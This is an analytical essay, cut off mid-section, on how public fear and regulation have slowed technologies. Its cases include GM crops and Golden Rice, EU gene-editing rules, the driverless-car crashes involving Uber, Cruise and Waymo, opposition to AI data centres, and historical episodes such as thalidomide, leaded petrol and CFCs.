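British newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food" in early 1999, and within months the big supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. Shoppers lost almost nothing. The first GM crops saved farmers money and work, but the food tasted the same and, apart from the GM tomato purée, was not noticeably cheaper. The affect heuristic makes a product with no obvious benefit seem riskier too. Competition strengthened the effect, because a supermarket could advertise that it had dropped GM ingredients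 but gained very little by keeping them. A worried minority of customers could therefore get the products removed for everyone.

Governments followed, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, although no law imposed a halt. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The halt ended when the EU allowed imports of a Bt sweet corn. By then, food with more than 0.9% GM content had to carry a label. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay.

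The ruling made little difference in the shops or on farms. In *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM food, attributes the near absence of GM crops in European fields to opposition from consumers and the market. Yet European farm animals eat millions of tonnes of imported GM soy a year, and their meat does not have to be labelled as GM-fed. Many Europeans who would refuse GM food therefore buy products from animals raised on GM soy.

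Americans had their own scare in 2000, when campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved only as animal feed. Companies recalled hundreds of products. Government scientists tested people who had reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the corn was responsible. Farmers stopped growing StarLink but kept planting other GM crops, which by then were probably too common for American food companies to replace cheaply.

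### Yields, pesticides and food safety

The best-known estimate of the crops' effects is *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim, 2014), which combined 147 studies. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22%, cut chemical pesticide use by 37% and raised farmers' profits by 68%. Insect-resistant crops accounted for most of these gains, raising yields by 25% and cutting pesticide use by 42%. Herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by only 9% and did not significantly reduce the quantity of pesticide used.

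Yield gains were also 14 percentage points higher in developing countries, where farmers often have fewer other ways to control pests. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), an account of a seminar that this pro-biotechnology organisation ran with an industry group, reports that Bt corn raised productivity by an average of 30% in four Philippine provinces. European farmers would probably have gained much less. The farmers who adopt a new seed first may also be better farmers, which would make the seed look more productive than it is. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no sign that GM crops had made American yields rise faster than before, and noted that heavy reliance on one weedkiller had produced resistant weeds.

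The evidence on food safety is more uniform. A 2010 European Commission summary of more than 130 research projects over 25 years concluded that GM plants were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The National Academies reached a similar conclusion about the GM foods then on sale, after examining animal experiments and comparing disease trends in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in western Europe, where most people had not. They found no differences in cancer, obesity, diabetes or allergies that they could link to GM food. Such a comparison could miss a small or rare effect, and a future crop might contain a new allergen, so each new crop still needs testing. But a large harm from the existing crops should have been visible by then.

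If GM crops are about as safe as other crops, a rich country that rejects them loses some farm income, but a poor country may lose more. In 2002, when more than two million Zambians were short of food, their government refused American corn that might be GM. It cited health risks and the danger that GM seed would spread and harm the country's farm exports to Europe.

### Golden Rice

Rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A, in their leaves but not in the grain. In 1999 scientists in Europe added genes that make the grain produce it too, which turns the grain yellow. They intended this Golden Rice for children who eat little besides rice. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five don't get enough vitamin A. The deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children each year,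 and more than half of them die within a year.

Greenpeace objected that a two-year-old would need to eat about 3 kilograms of Golden Rice a day to get enough vitamin A. Versions of the rice contain between 1.6 and 35 micrograms of beta-carotene per gram. If Greenpeace's figure was right for the version with the least beta-carotene, a child would need about 140 grams of the version with the most. Children also get some vitamin A from other food.

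Wesseler and Zilberman also cite a trial in which Golden Rice supplied vitamin A to children as effectively as pure beta-carotene in oil. A journal retracted the trial's main report in 2015 because the researchers had fed the rice to children in China without telling their parents that it was genetically modified, and could not prove they had obtained proper consent. An inquiry found no fault with the data, but parents had good reason to distrust scientists who hid the fact most likely to make them refuse.

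The dispute over the cost of delay starts from the question of why India had not approved Golden Rice. Studies before the rice's release had estimated that it would save a year of healthy life in India for $3 to $19, much less than other remedies, and its developers were giving the technology away. A government that considered only these costs and benefits would have approved it. Wesseler and Zilberman therefore infer that the Indian government saw some further cost, perhaps political, and calculate how large it must have been.

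In their model, a government can introduce the rice now or wait to learn whether the cost it fears is real. Nobody knows when that information will arrive. Waiting has option value, because the government may avoid a mistake it can't reverse, but children go without the rice in the meantime. A simplified version shows how the calculation works. Let *V* be the value of introducing the rice, *G* the feared cost and *q* the probability that the fear proves groundless. Introducing the rice now is worth *V* − (1 − *q*)*G* on average. Waiting is worth *qdV*, where *d* is a fraction that reduces the value of benefits that arrive later. The government will wait if

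*G* > *V*(1 − *qd*) / (1 − *q*).

Suppose *V* is $100 million, *q* is one half and *d* is two thirds. The government will then wait if the feared cost is above $133 million. If it had to decide now or never, it would reject the rice only if the feared cost was above $200 million. A feared cost too small to justify rejecting a technology can therefore still justify delaying it, and opponents can prolong the delay by raising a new fear whenever the old one is settled. Wesseler and Zilberman likewise find that raising new objections benefits opponents when a technology is close to approval.

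They calculate that the feared cost in India must have been at least $199 million a year for about a decade, and they estimate that India lost about 1.4 million years of life because of the delay. If all of those years came from young children who would otherwise have lived another 60 years, the total would be about 24,000 deaths. The Scientific American opinion article *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* used the estimate as evidence of the harm that opponents had done.

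That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The $199 million is the cost that would make the delay rational if nothing else had caused it, not a measure of anything the Indian government is known to have believed. The estimate of lives lost also assumes that Indian farmers could have planted an effective rice from about 2002, but the first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good. A much richer one followed in 2005.

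Stone and Glover (2016) argue in *Disembedding grain* that the main obstacle to Golden Rice was agricultural. Breeders had to cross the new trait into locally adapted varieties, and they had not managed this in the Philippines, where release seemed closest. Protesters destroyed a trial plot there in August 2013. The next year, the International Rice Research Institute, which led the breeding, reported that its Golden Rice yielded less than comparable local varieties, a problem the protesters had not caused. Indian breeders later found that an early version stunted a popular local rice because the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes.

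The need for Golden Rice had also changed. Stone and Glover point out that ordinary nutrition programmes had sharply reduced vitamin A deficiency in the Philippines. National surveys found it in about 40% of young children in 2003 and 15% in 2008, although the rate rose to about 20% in 2013. Even a productive Golden Rice might not reach the children still affected. Glover, Kim and Stone (2020) observe in *Golden Rice and technology adoption theory* that many of these children's families do not grow rice or are unlikely to adopt the varieties that carry the trait.

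Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied to their critics in *Golden Rice no progress to be seen do we still need it* and kept their main conclusion, that misguided regulation had caused the loss of millions of healthy life years. Regulation may well have worsened the technical problems. Developers generally need separate approval for each place where they insert a gene, so they have to commit to one version early and lose years if it grows badly. That makes it hard to tell how much of the delay was due to breeders and how much to regulators. But the evidence on yields is good reason not to blame opponents for all 1.4 million lost years of life.

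The cause of delay is clearer after 2021. The Philippines had approved Golden Rice as food in December 2019, and in July 2021 became the first country to allow farmers to grow it commercially. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had also cleared it as food, according to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*. Farmers in selected provinces had started planting it by late 2022. In October 2022, Greenpeace and Masipag, a Philippine network of farmers, scientists and campaigners, asked the Supreme Court to intervene.

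On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant. It cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects, good or bad, and invoked the precautionary principle, according to Pulta's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant* (2024). The court also told the government to improve its risk assessment and monitoring. It initially blocked applications for all GM crops, but in August narrowed the ban to the two in the case. PhilRice, the government institute that develops Golden Rice, appealed. In December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

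No technology, including the GM corn that Filipino farmers grow on 741,000 hectares, could meet a standard of full certainty. But nobody has shown how many children would have eaten Golden Rice since 2024 if the court had allowed it.

### Who owns the seed

Many opponents of GM crops object to more than the risk of eating them. In April 2026 the Philippines approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial growing. In Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026), Masipag said that such crops threatened health and biodiversity, and that corporate seed would replace traditional varieties and trap small farmers in debt. Masipag considers poverty the real cause of malnutrition and called for measures against it instead of "techno-fixes".

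The complaint about corporations is mostly wrong for these two kinds of rice. Public institutes bred both, and small farmers may save and replant Golden Rice without paying for a licence. The complaint has more force against GM crops in general. Bt corn seed costs Filipino farmers about twice as much as conventional hybrid seed, although the larger harvest usually more than makes up for it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that an Indiana farmer had infringed a patent held by Monsanto, then the largest seed company, by growing new crops from its soybeans without permission. After several mergers, four companies now sell about half of the world's commercial seed.

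Some critics regard Golden Rice itself as a way for the industry to win acceptance for its other products. Feeding trials cannot settle whether that suspicion is right, or whether a farmer will still be able to save seed in ten years. Someone can therefore accept every finding on food safety and still oppose the crops. Companies that respond with more safety data don't address these objections, and may seem to be avoiding them. Information about licence terms and seed prices would be more relevant.

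### Europe's new rules on gene editing

Newer methods, especially CRISPR, let breeders make small changes at chosen points in a plant's DNA, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 GMO law still applied to plants made this way. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and the member governments adopted them on 17 June 2026.

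The regulation covers plants whose own DNA breeders have altered at chosen points, or to which they have added genes from the same or a closely related species. It divides them into two categories, which European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic changes | Few, and of a kind that conventional breeding could produce | More extensive or complex |
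| Before sale | Officials verify that the plant belongs in the category | Full risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | Seed bags only, with varieties in a public database | Full labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing | No special right to ban | Allowed |
| Use in organic farming | Banned | Banned |

Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1, so the two traits behind the disputes of the 1990s stay under the stricter rules. To address worries about ownership, the regulation requires applicants for category 1 to declare relevant patents, and the Commission will supervise a voluntary code on fair licensing. Breeders may still patent the plants. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that there is still no separate route to approval for edited farm animals and microorganisms.

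Opponents of the EU's new rules on genetically modified plants mainly object to the lack of food labels. In *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), ARGE Gentechnik-frei, which represents Austria's GM-free food sector, complains that the rules remove traceability and consumer choice for most of these plants. Austria voted against the rules. Slovakia has asked the EU's Court of Justice to review the regulation, and German organic plant breeders and others have brought a second case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

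Without labels, supermarkets will find it harder to drop gene-edited ingredients as they dropped GM ones in 1999. This protects breeders from a boycott that safety evidence would not justify, but it also stops people from acting on objections unrelated to safety. Shoppers who later discover they have been eating edited food may react as they did to the unlabelled GM soybeans of 1996. But some of the new plants, such as wheat with less gluten, offer shoppers a benefit that those soybeans did not.

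None of this will be tested soon, because the regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the old GMO rules.

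## Driverless cars and data centres: permits and local opposition

Driverless cars and data centres need official permission to operate. States usually issue the permits for cars, and cities or counties usually issue those for data centres. Officials can therefore stop a company after one accident, and a few thousand local voters can block a data centre that people all over the world would have used. European supermarkets, by contrast, could drop GM food without asking any government.

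### Uber in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2018), but the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. At 1.3 seconds before impact, the system determined that emergency braking was needed. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to prevent erratic stops and relied on a human operator, who was looking at a phone.

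The National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the board blamed both the distracted operator and Uber's "inadequate safety culture", and asked federal regulators to review test vehicles before companies put them on public roads.

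Arizona's governor had welcomed Uber with very light rules, but suspended its testing eight days after Herzberg's death. Uber closed its Arizona programme in May](METRO Magazine).

A fatal crash in 2018 drove Uber's self-driving tests out of Arizona. The company resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December and sold its self-driving division in 2020. In surveys by AAA, a motoring organisation, the share of American drivers too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% shortly after the crash. But the crash barely slowed Uber's main competitor in Arizona, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Waymo began charging passengers for rides in the Phoenix suburbs before the end of 2018.

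### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran taxis with nobody at the wheel in San Francisco, where city officials had already complained that driverless cars got in the way of fire engines. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her in front of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her too, as even a good driver might have, and stopped. Almost any driver would then have known not to drive on. According to Fortune (2024), however, the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her.

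The next morning, Cruise staff met regulators and played a video of the crash over a poor internet connection. They did not mention the dragging, relying on the video to show it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it saw only part of the accident, according to Luu's summary of the later investigation. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of this omission, according to Cruise. The DMV also judged the cars unsafe.

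Cruise hired a law firm to investigate. The firm found poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality, but no intent to deceive regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission also opened investigations, Smart Cities Dive reports. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

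By then Cruise had taken its driverless cars off the road nationwide, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash may have sped up a decision it would have made anyway.

Waymo kept its permits throughout, although it answered to the same regulators and drove on the same streets. Officials evidently did not treat the crash as proof that all driverless cars were dangerous. If Cruise had described the dragging at once, regulators might still have suspended it, but they would have had less reason to doubt everything else it told them.

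### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has since driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. Its cars had covered 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel by March 2026, according to Waymo. EVwire gives the company's estimates of how many crashes it avoided over that distance, from which one can work out the approximate totals:

| Kind of crash | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo | Difference |
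|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 48 | 3 | −94% |
| Airbag deployed | 370 | 65 | −82% |
| Any injury | 860 | 155 | −82% |

The human figures come from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, describes how they built such benchmarks for eleven types of crash. Both the Waymo and human figures count crashes regardless of fault. In June 2026, for example, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. That counts as a serious-injury crash involving a Waymo.

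The two sets of records are hard to compare because people do not report every minor crash to the police, while federal rules require Waymo to report even small ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, therefore estimated which driverless crashes a human driver would have reported. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. This figure covers all reportable crashes, including those without injuries, so it does not contradict Waymo's 82%.

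The evidence for fewer injuries is strong, but the 94% reduction is based on only about three serious crashes. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 82% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still. The national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles would imply only two or three over Waymo's whole distance, too few to compare death rates. The benchmark covers surface streets, not motorways, and includes drunk drivers and old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests a comparison with new cars that have driver assistance, which would probably show a smaller reduction.

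A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In November 2026 federal safety officials opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over their behaviour around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin had driven past stopped school buses while the buses' red lights were flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so these violations add nothing to its injury figures. They still matter because the cars share software, so a mistake one car makes at a school bus is likely to recur across the fleet.

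In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If that is right, the car did better than a person would have, but the estimate came from Waymo's own model.

Some governments have still not allowed driverless cars, despite their better crash figures. In February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal for driverless taxis outside New York City, leaving in place the state's requirement for a human driver. In 2025 Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car. Drivers' unions campaigned against robotaxis in both places, and better crash figures do not address drivers' fear of losing work.

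### The cost of waiting for near-perfect cars

Keeping driverless cars off the road until they are almost perfect could lead to many avoidable deaths. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, published by the policy institute RAND, describes a 2017 calculation by its researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They compared three policies, which allowed driverless cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. The 10% policy saved more lives than the other two in nearly all the conditions they tried over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In some cases, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

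Early driverless cars save few people, but their main advantage is that they start to replace human drivers sooner. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die if humans drove every mile, and driverless cars take over another 2% of the miles each year after their introduction. By the tenth year they would cover 20% of the miles, and if they were 90% safer than human drivers by then, they would prevent 7,200 deaths that year. If the government had waited until that year to allow equally safe cars, they would cover only 2% of the miles and prevent 720 deaths. The difference would be larger if engineers needed experience on public roads to make the cars that safe.

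But an early run of crashes could set the technology back further than a cautious start would. In the first year of the example, cars 10% safer than human drivers would be involved in about 720 deaths instead of 800. Newspapers could name the 720 victims but not the 80 people saved. If the public reaction then delayed adoption by two years, 1,440 more people would die in the tenth year alone, which is more than the roughly 1,200 that the 10% safer cars would have saved in their first five years.

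But waiting ten years leads to 6,480 more deaths in that same tenth year. Fear of a backlash can therefore justify a short wait for a noticeably better car, but it justifies a long wait only if the backlash would last about as long. Most setbacks so far have affected single companies. The setbacks at Uber and Cruise are weak evidence about the 10% policy, though, because neither company had a fleet large enough to be involved in hundreds of deaths a year.

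Waymo's figures imply that its cars are more than 10% safer than human drivers, with about 3.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles. A city that turned away 10 million miles of robotaxi travel a year might therefore fail to prevent about 32 injury crashes annually. The number would be lower if passengers would otherwise have taken the subway, or if the cars drove around empty much of the time.

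### Polls on local data centres

A data centre is a building full of computers, and AI companies need very large ones to train and run their models. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey, published in May, in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one nearby and 48% were strongly opposed. A smaller share, 53%, opposed a local nuclear power plant (The Washington Times, 2026), despite nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl.

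Opposition to data centres was still growing in the summer. TechRadar reports that 75% of 2,045 registered voters polled for Heatmap Pro in mid-August opposed a data centre near their community, and that the share strongly in favour had fallen from 13% to 4% in a year. *The More People Learn About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 41% opposed a data centre within three miles, up from 28% in January. Differences in wording and answer options probably explain much of the gap between the two polls.

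Kennedy (2026), in *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative*, gives the reasons in more detail, based on a Pew survey of 10,548 adults in July and August. Since January, the share who considered data centres mostly bad for the quality of life nearby had risen from 30% to 49%, for home energy costs from 38% to 50%, and for the environment from 39% to 54%. Far fewer thought them bad for local jobs (24%) or tax revenue (21%). Few people claim to know much about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, so some of these opinions may still be easy to change.

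### Blocked projects and moratoria

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The total needs careful interpretation because it counts a project delayed by three months alongside one that its developer abandons. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months.

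Many governments have also paused new projects, usually while they write rules:

| Place | Decision in 2026 | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Governor paused environmental permits for large data centres in July | Up to a year |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | City paused applications in August | Four months |
| Memphis, Tennessee | Council voted 7–5 for a pause in October | 135 days |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Council extended an existing pause in November | Until 30 June 2027 |
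| Loudoun County, Virginia | Supervisors paused approvals for data centres and substations in November | 12 months |

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres. Maine's legislature had passed one earlier, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026).

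Voters have been even more decisive than legislators. By 4 November, they had decided 47 local measures on data centres and favoured tighter controls in 46 (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organised, so the results overstate hostility nationwide. Even so, they give local politicians clear reason to expect opposition from voters if they approve a data centre.

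### Electricity bills or distrust of AI

People might oppose a data centre because of its effects on their town or because of AI's effects on the world. A developer can address some local effects by paying for a power line or installing quieter cooling, but cannot make residents approve of AI.

Most of the evidence suggests that people oppose data centres because of their local effects. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, to 61%, in about four months, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed at 39%, so a general turn against AI cannot easily explain the increase. In Gallup's survey, half of opponents mentioned the effect on local resources and 22% mentioned quality of life. The head of the firm that polled for Heatmap Pro told Pluribus News that the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs".

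These worries have some basis. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that found 130 transmission projects approved in seven states in 2024 solely to connect private data centres. If a utility spreads the cost of these lines across all its customers, households pay for a connection they do not use. A data centre also draws on the local electricity supply, whereas a power plant adds to it.

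The official reasons for moratoria are less informative. Memphis's list included electricity, water, backup generators, noise and air quality, but not chatbots or lost jobs. A city's zoning powers cover land and buildings, so its lawyers would write much the same list whatever residents were angry about. Distrust of AI may also make people less willing to put up with the same noise. The Annenberg result shows that distrust did not drive the recent increase in opposition, but distrust may still account for part of the earlier opposition.

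### Slower research or different sites

Nobody has yet shown that local opposition slows AI research. Morgan Stanley analysts call public pushback a "binding constraint" on construction, according to Axios, but a developer that loses one site can often build on another. New York had attracted few of the largest data centres before its moratorium, and Boise, Idaho, banned "mega data centers" in November although it had no applications for any. Loudoun County's pause is more likely to matter. *Virginia's Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) describes the county as the country's data centre capital.

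Counts of blocked projects cannot settle the question because they do not show how much of the lost capacity the same companies built elsewhere, or how much later. Opposition is also only one cause of delay, so a one-year moratorium may not set back a project that already faced a two-year wait for a grid connection. Sightline Climate, a research firm, estimated in February that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 might arrive late, and Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* lists power supply and ordinary permitting problems among the reasons.

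Even a real shortage of computers might not affect research. AI companies use the same kinds of machines to answer customers' questions and to run experiments, and a company that had too few could raise its prices, limit its free products or postpone training a new model. A vote in Idaho could therefore delay a medical discovery or only make a chatbot slower, depending on the company's choice. Relocation also has drawbacks, because developers who avoid organised opposition may end up in towns that need the tax revenue badly enough to accept the noise and the higher bills.

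## How often warnings about technology proved right

Nuclear power, vaccines and GM crops are standard examples of useful technologies that fear slowed down. Writers choose these examples to show that fear was mistaken, so anyone who reasons only from them will conclude that it usually is. A fair comparison also needs harmful technologies that companies sold despite warnings, and harmful ones that somebody stopped in time. The last group is hard to identify. If regulators everywhere refuse a drug, it injures nobody, so it is difficult to tell whether they prevented a disaster or withheld a good medicine.

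### Thalidomide

Thalidomide is an exception, because the United States refused it while many other countries sold it. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal released it in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports that it was sold in 46 countries and advertised as completely safe. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, often shortened or missing limbs. Up to 40% of the babies with severe damage died in infancy.

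The American application to sell thalidomide went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA in 1960. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug unless the agency objected within 60 days. Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, despite constant pressure from the company, because she considered the evidence of its safety inadequate, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in patients and possible effects in pregnancy. In 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects.

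Kelsey had insisted on better evidence but had not predicted malformed limbs. The delay of about a year gave doctors elsewhere time to discover the harm. Some Americans were still harmed, because the company had given doctors 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised trials. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) reports that about 20,000 patients took them and that ten malformed babies were born as a result. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the American total at 17, including cases where the mother had obtained the drug abroad. East Germany did not sell thalidomide either, according to *Thalidomid-Embryopathie 60 Jahre* (2022).

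Thalidomide harmed more than 5,000 children in West Germany and about 2,000 in Britain, according to The Independent. At the same rates per person, the United States would have had roughly 7,000 to 16,000 cases if it had approved the drug. The actual number would probably have been lower, because Americans could have bought it for only about a year before doctors discovered the danger. If every country had refused thalidomide, people might now cite it as a useful drug that overcautious officials delayed.

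### The 1962 drug law and the missing drugs

Senator Estes Kefauver had already proposed a drug bill, aimed partly at lowering prices, but it lacked support. *Orphans in the Market* describes how, after thalidomide, Congress removed most of the measures on price competition and in October 1962 passed a version focused on safety and effectiveness. Companies now needed the FDA's permission before testing a drug on people, and had to prove in well-controlled studies that it worked. Drugs no longer received automatic approval after 60 days.

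The new rules on human trials addressed a real fault that thalidomide had exposed. The requirement to prove effectiveness was less relevant to the thalidomide case, since the drug was an effective sedative and the old law had been enough to keep it off the market.

Far fewer new drugs appeared after the 1962 law. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound had never been sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, according to a table from Stanford University. He used data from before the law to predict how many would have appeared without it, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year by buying fewer ineffective drugs, but lost $350–450 million through fewer new drugs, less information and weaker competition.

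Those losses matter only if the missing drugs were worth having. FDA officials replied that important new drugs were still arriving at the same rate. But in the ratings Peltzman analysed, experts judged less than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962, so the drugs the law kept off the market were evidently not mostly useless.

At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, had mentioned two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, but declined to make that judgement. Within a few years, doctors found that practolol could damage the eyes and scar the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use. American caution had therefore kept out at least one harmful drug.

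The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. Between 1968 and 1972, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs, partly because one sceptical official could block them. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau withdrew the agency's earlier assurances that American patients were missing nothing.

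Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, also used Britain to test whether the law had caused the decline. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and shock from thalidomide, but did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug and accounted for more than a third of the total increase. Their British data covered only two years before 1962, but the comparison suggests that Peltzman was right about the direction of the effect and overstated its size.

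Writers still use Peltzman's study to argue that delaying drugs kills patients, as *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* does. Peltzman himself was more cautious, concluding that the law had so far neither made drugs much safer nor delayed any extraordinary advance, although he suspected it was too strict about risk.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923, after engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died of lead poisoning. Sales stopped while the government investigated. At a conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson and the physician Alice Hamilton warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. After a study lasting several months, a government committee found no grounds for a ban but recommended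 further research. Sales resumed in 1926. For the next four decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of the research on the health effects.

The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined catalytic converters. The average lead level measured in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Using a model of how lead affects children, Michael McFarland and colleagues (2022) estimated that childhood exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of about 2.6 points per person. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, nearly a century after the US Surgeon General's 1925 conference on its dangers.

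Governments acted much sooner on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss over Antarctica. Governments agreed in September 1987 to cut production, before scientists published the aircraft measurements that tied the loss to chlorine.

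Action on CFCs since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, according to UN Environment Programme figures cited in slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (CHE, 2013). These totals come from projections of a world that kept using CFCs, so they are much less certain than the chemistry of ozone depletion. Early action was also cheaper than it would be for a technology with no replacement, because manufacturers could develop substitutes.

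### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

The warnings about lead and CFCs are well known because they proved right, so they can't show how often warnings are right. The European Environment Agency's first collection of historical cases, published in 2001, had the same problem because it contained only warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but none of the replies were suitable.

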